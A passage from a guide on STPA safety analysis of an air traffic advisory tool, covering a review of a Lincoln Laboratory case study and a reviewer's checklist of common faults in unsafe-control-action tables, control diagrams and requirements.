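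The review also found that "hazard" and "controller" have different meanings in STPA and at the FAA. The analysts had distinguished the two meanings of "controller" by writing "air traffic controller" for the person and "control agent" for STPA's general term.

The review covers one case study. Lincoln Laboratory is part of MIT and had a contract with the team it assessed. The review's proposal to test the constraints themselves is still useful. An analyst can run the same simulated traffic with and without a constraint, such as the 15-second withdrawal, and compare how often aircraft lose separation.

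### A reviewer's list

A reviewer who did not take part in the analysis can find many of its faults from the documents alone:

| Fault | How it shows in the documents | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| No UCAs for the tool | The UCA tables list only the air traffic controller and the crew, although the tool proposes clearances | A table for each proposal the tool can make |
| Somebody deleted a UCA because "the human will catch it" | The numbering has a gap, or a note says "mitigated by the air traffic controller" | The UCA back in the table, with the human check recorded as a safeguard and evidence that it works |
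| An arrow carries only the label "advice" | Nobody can tell from the diagram whether the tool sends alerts, forecasts or proposals | A separate label for each kind of message |
| No arrow leads back to the tool | The tool is supposed to avoid occupied levels, but the diagram shows no source for clearances | The missing input, or a record that the design lacks it |
| Nobody is responsible for retraining | Constraints on the model name "the system", and no feedback reaches the developer | A named organisation, a trigger for retraining and a person who approves the new version |
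| A person has to "verify" or "take appropriate action" | The requirement gives no information source and no time limit | Results of the information and time tests |
| A learned tool "must never" do something | The test plan contains no rate, sample size or runtime check | A performance limit for the model and a check on its output |
| "Not applicable" stands under duration | The proposal stays on the panel until somebody removes it | UCAs for withdrawing it too soon and leaving it too long |

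A gap in the numbering may just mean that the analyst merged two entries, so the reviewer should ask before assuming that somebody deleted a UCA. The reviewer can also pick a few requirements at random and trace each one back to a hazard, then pick a few UCAs and trace each one forward to a person or organisation that has agreed to meet the resulting constraint. If the forward traces repeatedly end at a box in the diagram instead, the requirements are not ready for the developer.
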